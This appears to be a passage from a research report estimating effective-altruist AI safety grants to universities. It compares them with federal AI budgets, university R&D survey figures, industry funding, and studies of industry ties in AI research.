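Money for students is harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* describes how Open Philanthropy has paid people directly to study for careers in AI policy. Universities presumably receive part of this money as tuition, though none is listed as the recipient. Leaving it all out makes the university total too low, but including it all would distort the comparison with AI research funding more, because tuition for a policy degree pays for teaching. There is a much stronger case for counting a fellowship for a doctoral student in a machine-learning lab. The money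 is also becoming harder to trace. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving passed its career development programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, according to Manifund.

Returned FTX money is also hard to count. The FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants included $1.5 million for Levine's alignment theory work at Cornell. Levine may have been able to spend only part of it, so either counting it in full or leaving it out could give the wrong total. If the $342,645 from Open Philanthropy replaced part of the lost FTX money, counting both awards in full would also count some of the same work twice. The $1.5 million is small compared with the uncertainty about that year's deep-learning round.

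### Grants that are not for technical AI research

The early-2025 list has 24 entries with amounts, worth $27.9 million. Universities received $11.4 million of this, or 41%. Two awards made up nearly four-fifths of the university money: $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $3.6 million for Thompson's lab at MIT. The remaining university awards came to $2.4 million, or 8.5% of the list's total value.

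The funder classifies both awards as safety grants. Whether to count them depends on what critics are claiming. If they mean that effective-altruist money shapes what universities say about AI, the governance centre at Oxford is clearly relevant. If they mean that it draws computer scientists away from other work, including the centre overstates the university amount, because few of its staff would otherwise be building or testing AI systems. Thompson's lab is harder to decide. Its research includes the costs of deep learning and the computing that machine-learning methods use. That work is about AI, but its purpose is to model trends rather than to make systems safer.

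A comparison with US government funding should either leave out grants to foreign universities or also count British and Canadian government funding. Otherwise the safety funders' share will look too large. The Oxford award alone is almost half of the university money on the early-2025 list, and two of the 19 university researchers in the deep-learning round worked in Canada, at Toronto and Concordia.

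Low overhead has the opposite effect. Coefficient Giving limits overhead to 10%, so at least $10.9 million of the $11.96 million for CHAI should have gone to the research itself. Several awards, including those to UT Austin and Illinois, are gifts, and universities often take even less from gifts. After the 22% correction for higher federal overhead, $20 million of safety grants might pay for as much research as roughly $25 million in federal awards. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about which grants to count.

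### A range for each year

The low estimates below include only publicly listed grants for technical research. The high estimates also include the MIT and Oxford awards and an allowance for funding missing from the lists.

| Year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3 million | $6 million |
| 2022 | $9 million | $24 million |
| 2023 | $9 million | $25 million |
| 2024 | $2 million | $13 million |
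| 2025 | $9 million | $41 million |
| 2026 | $7 million | $72 million |

The low figure for 2025 is $4.4 million in grants outside the technical call plus $5 million from the call, assuming that universities received a quarter of its annual funding. The $4.4 million covers CHAI, Steinhardt's lab, UT Austin, Kang's audit research at Illinois and Berkeley's InterACT Lab, whose $775,000 grant is spread over two years. For the high figure, the assumed share of the call is three-quarters, or $15 million a year. The high figure also includes the MIT and Oxford money, with the two awards that have no stated period spread over two years. This brings the grants outside the call to $13 million, which is then doubled to allow for missing grants, intermediaries and other funders.

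The doubling is a guess, but it doesn't seem excessive. The other core and close funders together gave nearly $150 million in 2025. If 5% of that reached universities, it would be about $7 million, more than half of the allowance. The joint programme with the National Science Foundation, which is itself difficult to count, could make up some of the rest.

The estimate of about $20 million assumes that universities received half of the call. On that basis, the annualised table gives $17.7 million for 2025, and including the Oxford, Illinois and InterACT awards and the latest MIT gift would raise it to about $23 million. A rough top-down check gives a similar result. If technical research at universities received 8.5% of Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025, the same share as on the early-2025 list, the awards would total $30 million, or $15 million a year over two years, before counting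 older grants such as CHAI's. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the 2025 grants of the funder's technical safety team at more than $150 million, so the $30 million would be about a fifth of that. The 8.5% is based on only 24 grants, however, and one more award the size of Oxford's would change it a lot.

The estimates for earlier years use the same approach, but those years had no large call for proposals to allocate. The low figure for 2024 is almost certainly too low because it includes only the CHAI grant. It assumes that every lab in the deep-learning round had finished spending by the end of 2023, and it omits smaller grants to places like Yale and Northeastern. The high figures for 2022 and 2023 may be too high, since Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants to all recipients totaled only about $46 million in 2023.

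The range for 2026 is too wide to be very useful. Its low end includes only earlier grants that are still running. Its high end assumes that universities will receive 10% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit, and that they will spend it over two years, starting immediately. The high end is probably too high, because the funder committed a large part of the money in August or later. The funder's growth also may not reach universities. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026, and no university grant named here is that large. Coefficient Giving presumably has a list of who received the technical call's money, which would narrow the 2025 and 2026 estimates more than any other single record.

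## Government funding and total university spending on computing research

US universities spent just under $4 billion on computing research in fiscal 2024, and the federal government paid for about two-thirds of it. Nobody publishes the AI part of that total, but a reasonable estimate is about $1.4 billion, not counting AI research in engineering and medicine. The federal AI budget for the same year was $3.9 billion, but much of it goes to government laboratories and companies rather than universities.

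### The federal AI budget

The standard figures for federal AI funding come from an annual supplement to the president's budget, produced by the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), came out in May 2026 and divides AI funding into two categories. Core AI, meaning programmes mainly about AI, came to $2,237.0 million in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $2,357.4 million in 2025. Crosscut AI, the AI part of other computing programmes, adds $1,674.3 million and $1,833.9 million, for totals of $3.91 billion in 2024 and $4.19 billion in 2025.

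Agencies classify each programme by its main purpose. NITRD's examples of core AI include general methods for machine learning and machine vision, research on attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals, and chips designed for neural networks, but not brain-inspired computing in general. Work on robots, data analysis or human-computer interaction belongs to other categories, and only its AI-related fraction counts as crosscut.

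| Agency, fiscal 2024 ($ million) | Core AI | Crosscut AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 290.3 | 979.8 | 1,270.1 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 550.0 | 274.9 | 824.9 |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | 359.4 | 123.9 | 483.3 |
| Energy Department, except nuclear security | 291.6 | 115.9 | 407.5 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | None listed | 322.3 |
| ARPA-H (advanced health research) | 27.2 | 108.4 | 135.6 |
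| All others | 396.2 | 71.4 | 467.6 |
| Total | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |

NSF is the largest funder of core AI, but NIH is well ahead once crosscut AI is included. NIH accounts for 59% of the crosscut total, and it seems to have calculated its figure with a formula. It counted 40.3% of its large-scale data research as AI in 2024, in 2025 and in its proposal for 2026, even though the proposal would have cut that research by about 40%. The share would probably have varied more if NIH had counted individual projects. The crosscut total is therefore much less reliable than its rounding to the nearest $100,000 suggests.

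Both categories include defence money. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the rest of the Defense Department (which the supplement calls the Department of War) provided $681.7 million, or 30%, of core AI funding in 2024. This total includes the Army, Navy and Air Force research organisations and the Missile Defense Agency. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency added $60.0 million. But the defence figures are incomplete. DARPA has no row in the crosscut table, although it spent $677.2 million on electronics research that year, some of it presumably on chips for AI. The intelligence community's research agency takes part in the programme but has no row in any budget table.

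The figures also change between editions. For 2024, an older NITRD page listed core AI at $1,789.0 million and the combined total at $2,977.5 million; the new total is 31% higher. NITRD described the older series as "nondefense", although its list of contributing agencies included several Defense Department offices. Without DARPA, the new core figure would be $1,914.7 million, much closer to the old one, so a change in how NITRD treats DARPA may explain most of the increase in core AI. It would not explain the $486 million increase in crosscut AI, since DARPA isn't in that table.

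### Why the federal total is not university money

The supplement shows which agency provides the money but not who receives it. Some agencies do much of their AI research themselves. The Food and Drug Administration ($86.3 million of core AI), the Department of Veterans Affairs ($47.0 million) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ($41.6 million) employ their own scientists. The Energy Department supports a network of national laboratories, and DARPA pays companies as well as professors.

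Growth in federal core AI funding may not reach universities. The Energy Department's core AI budget rose by $109.5 million between 2024 and 2025, almost as much as the federal total rose, while NSF's was flat.

Universities' own accounts give a rough upper limit on how much federal AI money went to their computing research. Federal agencies paid for $2,597.4 million of university computing research, on all topics, in fiscal 2024. Even if all of that research had been about AI, a third of the $3,911.3 million federal AI budget would still have gone elsewhere. Some of that third would have gone to university hospitals and engineering departments, but dividing safety grants by the federal total clearly does not give their share of academic AI funding.

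The tables also record budget authority, the amount Congress allows an agency to commit. A university might not spend an award from the 2024 budget until 2026 or later, for the same reasons that a lab's spending lags behind a foundation's awards.

The National AI Research Institutes, research hubs that NSF leads and several other agencies help to fund, are one item in the federal AI total that does mostly reach universities. They received $69.0 million in 2024, down from $118.5 million the year before, according to NITRD. Even the 2024 amount is more than three times the estimate of about $20 million for all effective-altruist safety grants to universities in 2025, and it is less than 2% of the federal AI total.

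### One agency, three totals

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the agency that matters most to computer science professors, but figures for its AI budget vary widely by source. NSF publishes its own total in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request. The table below compares NSF's figures with NITRD's for the same years.

| NSF funding for AI ($ million) | 2024 | 2026 proposed | Change |
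|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD, core AI only | 550.0 | 412.0 | −25% |
| NITRD, core plus crosscut | 824.9 | 516.7 | −37% |
| NSF's own total | 635.7 | 655.2 | +3% |

The administration's 2026 proposal would increase NSF's AI funding by 3% according to NSF's own total, but cut it by 37% according to the combined NITRD figure. NSF's total is lower than the NITRD figure in 2024 and higher in 2026, so no fixed adjustment converts one into the other. NSF notes that its AI funding may overlap with other topics, so an agency that wants to protect its AI total can count more of its existing work as AI.

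Within NSF's total, the computing directorate's AI funding would have fallen from $342.2 million to $284.5 million, while AI funding would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from about $2 million to $24 million in geosciences. Computer science departments would have had less AI money to apply for, even on the count that shows an increase.

#### Does NSF provide a quarter of federal AI money at universities?

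The National Science Foundation's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation* puts NSF's investments at roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities. If this figure were reliable, we could estimate total federal support by multiplying an estimate of NSF's university AI grants by four, but the fact sheet doesn't explain how NSF calculated it.

The percentage closely matches NSF's share of all federal core AI funding in 2024, which was 24.6% ($550.0 million) and covered recipients wherever they worked. This could be a coincidence. But if NSF derived its figure this way, the figure measures its share of the federal AI budget, not its share of AI research at universities.

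NSF's share of federal core AI funding at universities would equal its share of all federal core AI funding only if other agencies sent universities as large a part of their AI money as NSF does. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a newsletter post about NSF's budget, estimates that about 80% of NSF's research and education money goes to universities. At that rate, $440 million of its core AI funding would go to them. If that were a quarter of federal core AI funding at universities, the total there would be $1.76 billion, or 79% of all federal core AI funding. It is hard to believe that the Energy Department or the Food and Drug Administration sends universities that large a part of its AI money. If the other agencies sent half of their core AI money to universities, NSF's share of the university total would be about 34%.

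The 25% figure is more plausible if crosscut AI is included. NSF's university money would then be about $660 million and the total would be $2.64 billion, so the other agencies would need to send 64% of their AI funding to universities. That share seems high, but NIH is the largest of these agencies and much of its money goes to medical schools.

The 80% may also be wrong for AI. According to the fact sheet, more than $200 million was for about 400 AI startups in 2025. NSF runs its small-business programmes through its technology directorate, which accounts for only $72.2 million of NSF's AI total in both 2024 and the 2026 request, so most of the startup money seems to be outside that total. NSF's 25% is probably too low for core AI and could be about right on a broad definition. The 25% implies that universities receive between $1.8 billion and $2.6 billion a year in federal AI money across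 all departments.

### What universities report spending

Using universities' own accounts avoids the problem of tracing federal money to its recipients. Every year the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of NSF, asks all US universities and colleges with significant research how much they spent on research, in which fields, and who funded it. The figures below for computer and information sciences come from the Center's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

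| Source of funds, fiscal 2024 | Computing R&D | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $2,597.4 million | 65.7% |
| Universities' own funds | $856.5 million | 21.7% |
| Business | $188.4 million | 4.8% |
| Nonprofit organisations | $109.6 million | 2.8% |
| All other sources | $107.8 million | 2.7% |
| State and local government | $95.7 million | 2.4% |
| Total | $3,955.5 million | 100% |

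University spending on computing research rose by 9.4% in fiscal 2024, slightly faster than university research spending as a whole, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). For most universities, that fiscal year ran from July 2023 to June 2024.

The Defense Department paid for $1.2 billion of university computing research, about 46% of the federal total and far more than all nonprofits and businesses combined. Anyone worried that funders shape computer science by choosing what to pay for has at least as much reason to examine the department as those other funders, although some of its money goes to specialised laboratories rather than ordinary university departments.

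Safety grants may appear in two rows of the survey. Its instructions put money from foundations under nonprofit organisations, but gifts that donors designate for research go under "all other sources" (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2025). The $109.6 million from nonprofits might therefore exclude Open Philanthropy's gifts to UT Austin and Illinois. The same rule can exclude company gifts from the business total, so the $188.4 million reported there probably underestimates corporate support.

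The universities' own funds also include any overhead that an outside funder doesn't pay. In the earlier example of a $330,000 foundation grant, the survey would attribute about $74,000 of overhead to the university. This doesn't change the total of $3,955.5 million, but it slightly understates how much research foundations choose to support.

### Problems with the survey

The main problem is that the survey has no category for AI. Computer and information sciences is one of its 40 research fields, and the total for that field includes work on databases, networks, programming languages and theory, whether or not it involves AI.

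A lot of AI research also falls outside the computing category. Universities reported spending $4,415.7 million on electrical, electronic and communications engineering, more than on computing, and $2,572.7 million on mechanical engineering, which includes much of robotics. Statisticians also work on machine learning, and medical schools use it in research that they report under health sciences.

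The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics also breaks expenditure down by university, but these figures can depend more on how a university classifies its computer scientists than on how many it has. Berkeley, which has one of the leading AI faculties in the world, reported only $15.9 million in computing, against $216.0 million in engineering. Carnegie Mellon reported $226.5 million in computing. Berkeley's computing figure is probably low because its electrical engineers and computer scientists share a department in its engineering college. The 2021 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at $2.4 million a year, equals 15% of that figure, which probably overstates the grant's relative size. National totals are safer because some of these differences cancel out.

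Other errors are easier to put a number on:

- **Transfers between universities.** If one university wins a grant and passes part of it to another, both report the money. Universities reported $6.0 billion of such income across all fields, about 5% of all research spending. At the same rate, computing would include roughly $200 million of double counting.
- **Defence laboratories.** Johns Hopkins reported the most computing research of any university, $302.8 million, but its total includes the Applied Physics Laboratory, which works largely for the military. The laboratory spent $2,550 million across all fields. Most of the rest of Johns Hopkins's research is medical, so the laboratory probably did most of the computing.
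- **Missing university money.** The survey covers only spending that a university accounts for separately as research. A professor's time may not appear if the salary comes from a general teaching budget, and about 6% of universities could not report start-up packages for new faculty or similar internal funds. New buildings are excluded as well.

Defence laboratories are also counted inconsistently. The university spending figures exclude federally funded research centres that universities run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which a separate survey covers. They include the Applied Physics Laboratory because it has a different legal status.

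Seven universities accounted for a third of national university spending on computing research: Johns Hopkins, Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon, UT Austin, the University of Southern California, Penn State and MIT. Several of these do large amounts of defence research. A typical computer science department has a much smaller budget, so a safety grant of $500,000 a year would matter more there than the national figures suggest.

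### How much of it is AI?

NSF's budget gives one way to estimate AI's share of university computing research. NSF's computing directorate had $989.4 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), and NSF counted $342.2 million of that, or 35%, as AI funding. If the same share applies to all university spending on computing research, about $1.37 billion went to AI in fiscal 2024.

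The Defense Department, companies and universities may well divide their money differently from NSF, and companies have strong reasons to favour AI. The boundary of AI research is also unclear, since a computer security project that uses machine learning could be counted as AI or as security. It seems reasonable to assume that AI receives between a quarter and a half of university spending on computing research, or $1 billion to $2 billion.

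The other corrections are smaller. Removing $200 million of double counting and all spending reported by Johns Hopkins would reduce computing expenditure to about $3.45 billion and the AI estimate to $1.2 billion. Adding AI research in engineering, statistics and medicine would raise the AI estimate, probably by more than those removals would lower it.

These figures are only loosely consistent with NSF's 25% claim. If AI makes up 35% of university computing research, federal agencies paid for about $0.9 billion of AI research in that field. The fact sheet implies at least $1.8 billion across all departments, so at least another $0.9 billion in federal AI money would have to be outside computing. NIH's large crosscut budget makes that possible. But much of that money would pay for people who apply AI to medical data, and critics don't accuse effective-altruist donors of diverting those researchers.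 The narrower estimate of $1–2 billion is therefore more useful for assessing the critics' charge.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

These expenditure figures all predate the second Trump administration, which has since disrupted federal research funding. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) describes mass cancellations of existing grants and a slower pace of new ones. NSF ended more than 1,000 grants in the spring of 2025. Education research lost the most, so the direct effect on AI labs was probably smaller than one would expect from that number. But canceling a grant is more disruptive than rejecting an application for the same amount, because it stops work that a professor has already hired students to do.

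For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed much deeper cuts. NSF's budget would have fallen by 56.9%, from $9.06 billion to $3.90 billion, and its computing directorate's by 65.0%, to $346.3 million. Core and crosscut AI funding across all agencies would have fallen from $4.19 billion to $2.82 billion. That reduction of almost $1.4 billion is larger than the amount Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026, if that amount is not far above $1 billion.

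The proposal would also have changed what computer scientists work on. Because NSF planned to protect AI, AI would have received $284.5 million of the computing directorate's $346.3 million, or 82%, compared with 35% in 2024. Funding for all other computing research would have fallen from $647 million to $62 million. This is an example of how a funder could crowd out other subjects, and the sums are far larger than any safety grantmaker's.

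Congress rejected most of this. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, about 3% less than the year before, according to Widder. Congress kept the main research account at $7,176.5 million and directed that no directorate's funding should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level.

NSF did not follow that direction. Widder finds that all six traditional research directorates, including computing, fell below the floor and together lost $860 million, or 16%. The technology directorate, which funds more work at companies, gained $283 million. By late June 2026, NSF had made roughly half as many awards as by the same time a year earlier. By the end of the fiscal year, it had withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

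If computing bore a proportionate share of the $1.4 billion and 80% of that share would have gone to universities, then universities lost about $150 million in new computing awards. That is more than seven times the estimate for safety grants to universities in 2025. The actual loss could be higher or lower, because NSF hasn't explained how it chose what to hold back. Some universities may also have lost more than others. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reports that NSF may be limiting funding to certain institutions for unclear reasons.

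The slowdown affects the money available for new projects more than it affects total spending, because labs are still spending earlier grants. Safety funders gave more over the same period, so their share of the money for new projects has probably risen faster than their share of total university spending.

NIH's total has been steadier, but Kim (2026) reports in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* that the total masks deeper disruption for researchers. NIH's crosscut AI funding therefore may not have reached universities as planned.

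Funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2027 is unsettled. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asks for $3.96 billion in discretionary funding, again less than half of its current budget, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. The request includes $655.23 million for AI, the same as the year before. According to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026), House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF, Senate appropriators backed a modest increase, and the deadline for an agreement is 11 December. After what happened in 2026, even a generous law would not guarantee that universities receive the money.

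### Public funding in other countries

Europe and China add substantially to the worldwide total, but their figures are not comparable with those in the US survey. The European Commission has said it plans to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through its Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes. That figure includes money for companies and for the adoption of AI as well as for university research, and it excludes spending by national governments, which pay for most public research in the EU.

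Money for universities is easier to identify in Britain. In 2024, the main public funder of engineering research announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs, or about £16 million a year over roughly five years. The government had also announced £117 million for 12 centres to train doctoral students in AI. Ordinary project grants come on top of these programmes. The hubs alone receive about as much each year as universities worldwide receive from effective-altruist safety grants.

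No reliable current figure exists for China. In 2019, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. Their estimate included military work and research outside universities. Chinese spending has probably grown a lot since then. A worldwide total should include it, but effective-altruist grants rarely go to Chinese universities, so a total without China better reflects the places where those grants could have had an effect.

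## Industry money in university AI research

US universities reported that companies paid for $188.4 million of their computing research in fiscal 2024. If AI made up 35% of that, the same share as at the National Science Foundation's computing directorate, companies spent about $66 million on academic AI research. That is more than three times the estimate for effective-altruist safety grants to universities in 2025. Companies probably favour AI more than the government does, so $66 million may well be too low. The estimate also leaves out several kinds of support that universities report under another heading or don't report at all.

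### How companies support academics

| Channel | Example | Place in the US university survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored research | IBM's joint AI lab with MIT: $240 million over ten years, announced in 2017 | Business |
| Gifts and faculty awards | Google's Research Scholar awards: up to $60,000 each | "All other sources" or the university's own funds |
| PhD fellowships | Nvidia's graduate fellowships: up to $60,000 each | Depends on whether the university handles the money |
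| Joint appointments | Company executives on the faculty of Toronto's Vector Institute: amount unknown | None, if the company pays directly |
| Internships | Three months at $10,000 a month: $30,000 (assumed) | None |
| In-kind computing | Nvidia's computing for British safety research: $250 million over five years | Probably none |

IBM's commitment to the MIT lab averages $24 million a year, slightly more than the estimated total of effective-altruist safety grants to universities, although some of IBM's money probably pays its own scientists.

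Gifts are harder to find in the accounts. The National Science Foundation's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey FY 2025* counts an unrestricted gift as the university's own money and a grant from a company's charitable foundation as nonprofit funding, under the same rules as in 2024. Google calls its awards unrestricted, but it gives them for a particular professor's research, so a university would probably report them under "all other sources". Older totals may be less consistent, because the instructions on gifts that arrive through a university's own foundation date only from the *Higher Education Research and Development Survey FY 2023*.

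Awards from a single programme can also be counted under several funding categories. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, Schmidt Sciences, a British government agency and the Cooperative AI Foundation jointly offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, according to Manifund. A US university that won an award would have to work out how much of it was business money. Amazon and the National Science Foundation jointly funded a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, and universities may well have reported all of those awards as federal.

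Whether the survey counts a PhD fellowship depends on who receives the payment. The survey includes tuition support for students who work on research, but a stipend that a company pays directly to a student would not pass through the university's research accounts. Many academics have had this kind of support. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received funding or fellowships from the company.

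Joint appointments and internships are usually missing from university accounts because the company pays the researcher directly. The survey explicitly excludes professors' work at outside institutions if it isn't in the university's financial records. The missing sums could be large. If 1,000 doctoral students a year each took the internship in the table, together they would earn $30 million, equal to 16% of the business total.

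Donated computing is probably the biggest omission. The survey covers spending from a university's operating funds and has no instructions about donated computing. When Open Philanthropy gave Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley $2.6 million to buy computing resources, Berkeley could report the purchases as research spending. If a chip company had donated the same computing, there would have been no purchase to report. Nvidia's British commitment has a stated value of $50 million a year, two and a half times the estimate for effective-altruist safety grants to universities worldwide. However, that figure is not a cost, and some of the commitment may go elsewhere than universities.

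Trends in the business total are therefore hard to interpret. According to Gowder, business was the only source of university research money that did not grow after inflation in fiscal 2024. That finding covers all fields, but even a total for AI alone would appear to show a fall in company support if companies shifted from contracts to donated computing.

### Measuring ties through people and papers

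Other researchers have looked for industry ties in professors' careers and in published papers. They counted people or papers, not dollars, so their results can't be added to the figures above.

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding histories of 267 computer science professors at four leading universities for *The Grey Hoodie Project*. For 149 of them, they could tell whether the professor had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies, and 77 (52%) had. The share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 118 had received any, to 73%, if all of them had. When the Abdallas also counted doctoral fellowships and past jobs, including internships and consulting, 84% of the professors with known histories had a tie to at least one of the companies.

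The Abdallas' figure of 58% for professors who work on AI ethics is based on only 33 people. It also matches the figure for AI professors in general, since 48 of the 83 with known funding histories had received company money, so the data don't suggest that companies were especially keen to fund ethicists. And because the Abdallas counted funding at any point in a career, a small award 15 years ago counts as much as a current million-dollar gift.

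Studies of co-authorship can cover many more people. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that 38% of papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2020 had an author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes their results in more detail. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, labelled the authors' employers on 58,687 papers about language processing. They found an industry author on 28% of the papers overall and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only about a tenth of the papers with an industry author came entirely from companies, so most were at least partly academic work.

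Acknowledgements are better evidence of industry funding than co-authorship, because company and university researchers can write a paper together without the company giving the university any money. A student may have done the work as an intern, for example, or two friends may have had the idea at a conference. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten top AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data.

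In 2020, 38% of papers in one study had an industry co-author, while 11% of papers in the other acknowledged industry funding. The studies covered somewhat different conferences (Gnewuch and Ruas had to leave out NeurIPS, for example), but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three to one. Much of industry's involvement in AI papers seems to consist of people and equipment, not grants.

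The acknowledgements also suggest a larger role for companies than the university accounts do. Between 2018 and 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported about five times as many papers as industry did. In the 2024 accounts, they paid for about 15 times as much university computing research as industry did. Some of the difference arises because the conferences are international and include papers by company staff. The inclusion of China matters a lot. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) ranks academic institutions by their number of joint papers with companies at two major conferences, and eight of the top ten are Chinese.

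#### How much do authors leave out?

Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound, because authors sometimes forget or omit a funder. The best evidence on the size of this problem comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading general science journals. They searched public records for recent funding, jobs or collaborations linking the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such links for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned one.

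Public records of company funding were very incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with the CVs of academics who had served as the journals' editors. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding statements or companies' lists of awards.

Acknowledgements probably miss a substantial part of industry funding in AI as well, but this doesn't justify multiplying the 11% for AI papers by seven. The 14% is a share of funded years, not of papers, and it comes from a small group of editors in another field. A tenth of the authors also accounted for 79% of company support, and many of the missing years probably belong to people whose ties the researchers had already found.

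### Why companies matter more than their grants suggest

A company can affect what academics work on without giving them anything. Three routes seem especially important in AI.

In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, according to Brookings. Canada's national computing service for researchers could meet only 20% of demand for the chips used to train AI models. A US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on shared computing, data and other tools for AI researchers. That is about $430 million a year, more than twice what companies pay in cash for university computing research. A lab that depends on a company's cloud credits has a reason to choose projects the company will support.

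Almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Doctoral students who hope to join a company have a reason to choose topics that companies hire for, whoever pays their stipends. Companies were also hiring about eight times as many AI professors from US computer science departments as in 2006. Each departure takes away a potential supervisor as well as the professor's research.

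Industry produced 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Researchers need a company's permission to study the inner workings of its private models, and the company can refuse or set conditions. Researchers who can only send a model questions also depend on the company to keep that version available.

AI papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The gap may exist because companies are good at choosing strong researchers, but academics are still building on the work that companies chose.

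This influence can't be given a dollar figure in a table of research funding. Safety funders have some of the same advantages on a smaller scale, since they also pay for computing and offer students a route to jobs at nonprofits. But they don't own the leading models, and they can't hire most of the AI graduates in a given year.

### Do industry ties change what academics study?

An industry tie alone doesn't show that funding changed a researcher's agenda, because companies may fund professors whose work they already liked. Bosten and Kleinberg call an industry affiliation a conflict of interest by definition, but say it isn't necessarily a problem, since many researchers have good reasons to want the money and equipment.

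Yamauchi and Katsurai provide some direct evidence for this reply. They identified 1,919 papers with both company and university authors among 20,549 from 2010 to 2023. In recent years, about 80% of these joint papers had an academic as first author. They trained a language model to distinguish the joint papers' abstracts from those of papers with no company author. The model was right 61% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right about half the time. It should have done better if companies had pushed their academic partners towards very different subjects.

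This is a fairly weak test, though. An abstract may not show which questions the authors chose not to ask. And if companies have shifted the whole field, by hiring researchers or setting the benchmarks everyone uses, papers with and without company authors would look alike.

The social media study found a clearer pattern, with industry ties unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This could be because companies prefer to fund research on users' mistakes over research on their own products, or because researchers who study sharing need more data from the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that company funding changed what anyone studied.

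Neil Thompson's lab at MIT shows how little a list of funders may reveal. The Brookings article, which warns about industry's dominance of AI research, lists Microsoft, IBM, the National Science Foundation and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) as funders of the lab's project. Someone could cite this list to argue that the lab serves industry, the government or effective altruism, though the article's conclusions fit poorly with at least the first claim. Critics of effective-altruist funding, like critics of industry funding, need evidence that researchers would have studied something else without the money.

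### Safety grants from AI companies

AI companies also pay academics to work on safety. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in fast grants, partly funded by Eric Schmidt, for topics such as interpretability and the supervision of AI systems more capable than people. University labs, doctoral students, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply. Two months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had launched an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The Forum gave out most of this money in 2024 and 2025 and now seems to be winding the fund down, according to Manifund.

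These programmes support many of the same topics as Coefficient Giving, but their money should generally count as industry funding because it comes from companies. It is then included in the totals for academic AI research and safety research, but not in the effective-altruist amount.

Counting company safety grants together with effective-altruist grants could make a big difference for 2024. If universities received half of each programme's money, and spent the OpenAI money in one year and the Forum's over two, they would have had about $7.5 million in company safety grants that year. Effective-altruist grants came to an estimated $2 million to $13 million, so adding the company money would raise the range to about $9.5 million to $20.5 million.

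Some programmes mix the two kinds of money:

- **The AI Safety Fund.** Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, contributed to it alongside the companies and several foundations.
- **The Alignment Project.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs this pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is close to effective altruism.

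The Alignment Project's backers don't publish how much each of them gave. A low estimate of effective-altruist funding can reasonably exclude such mixed money, while a high estimate can include a plausible fraction of it.

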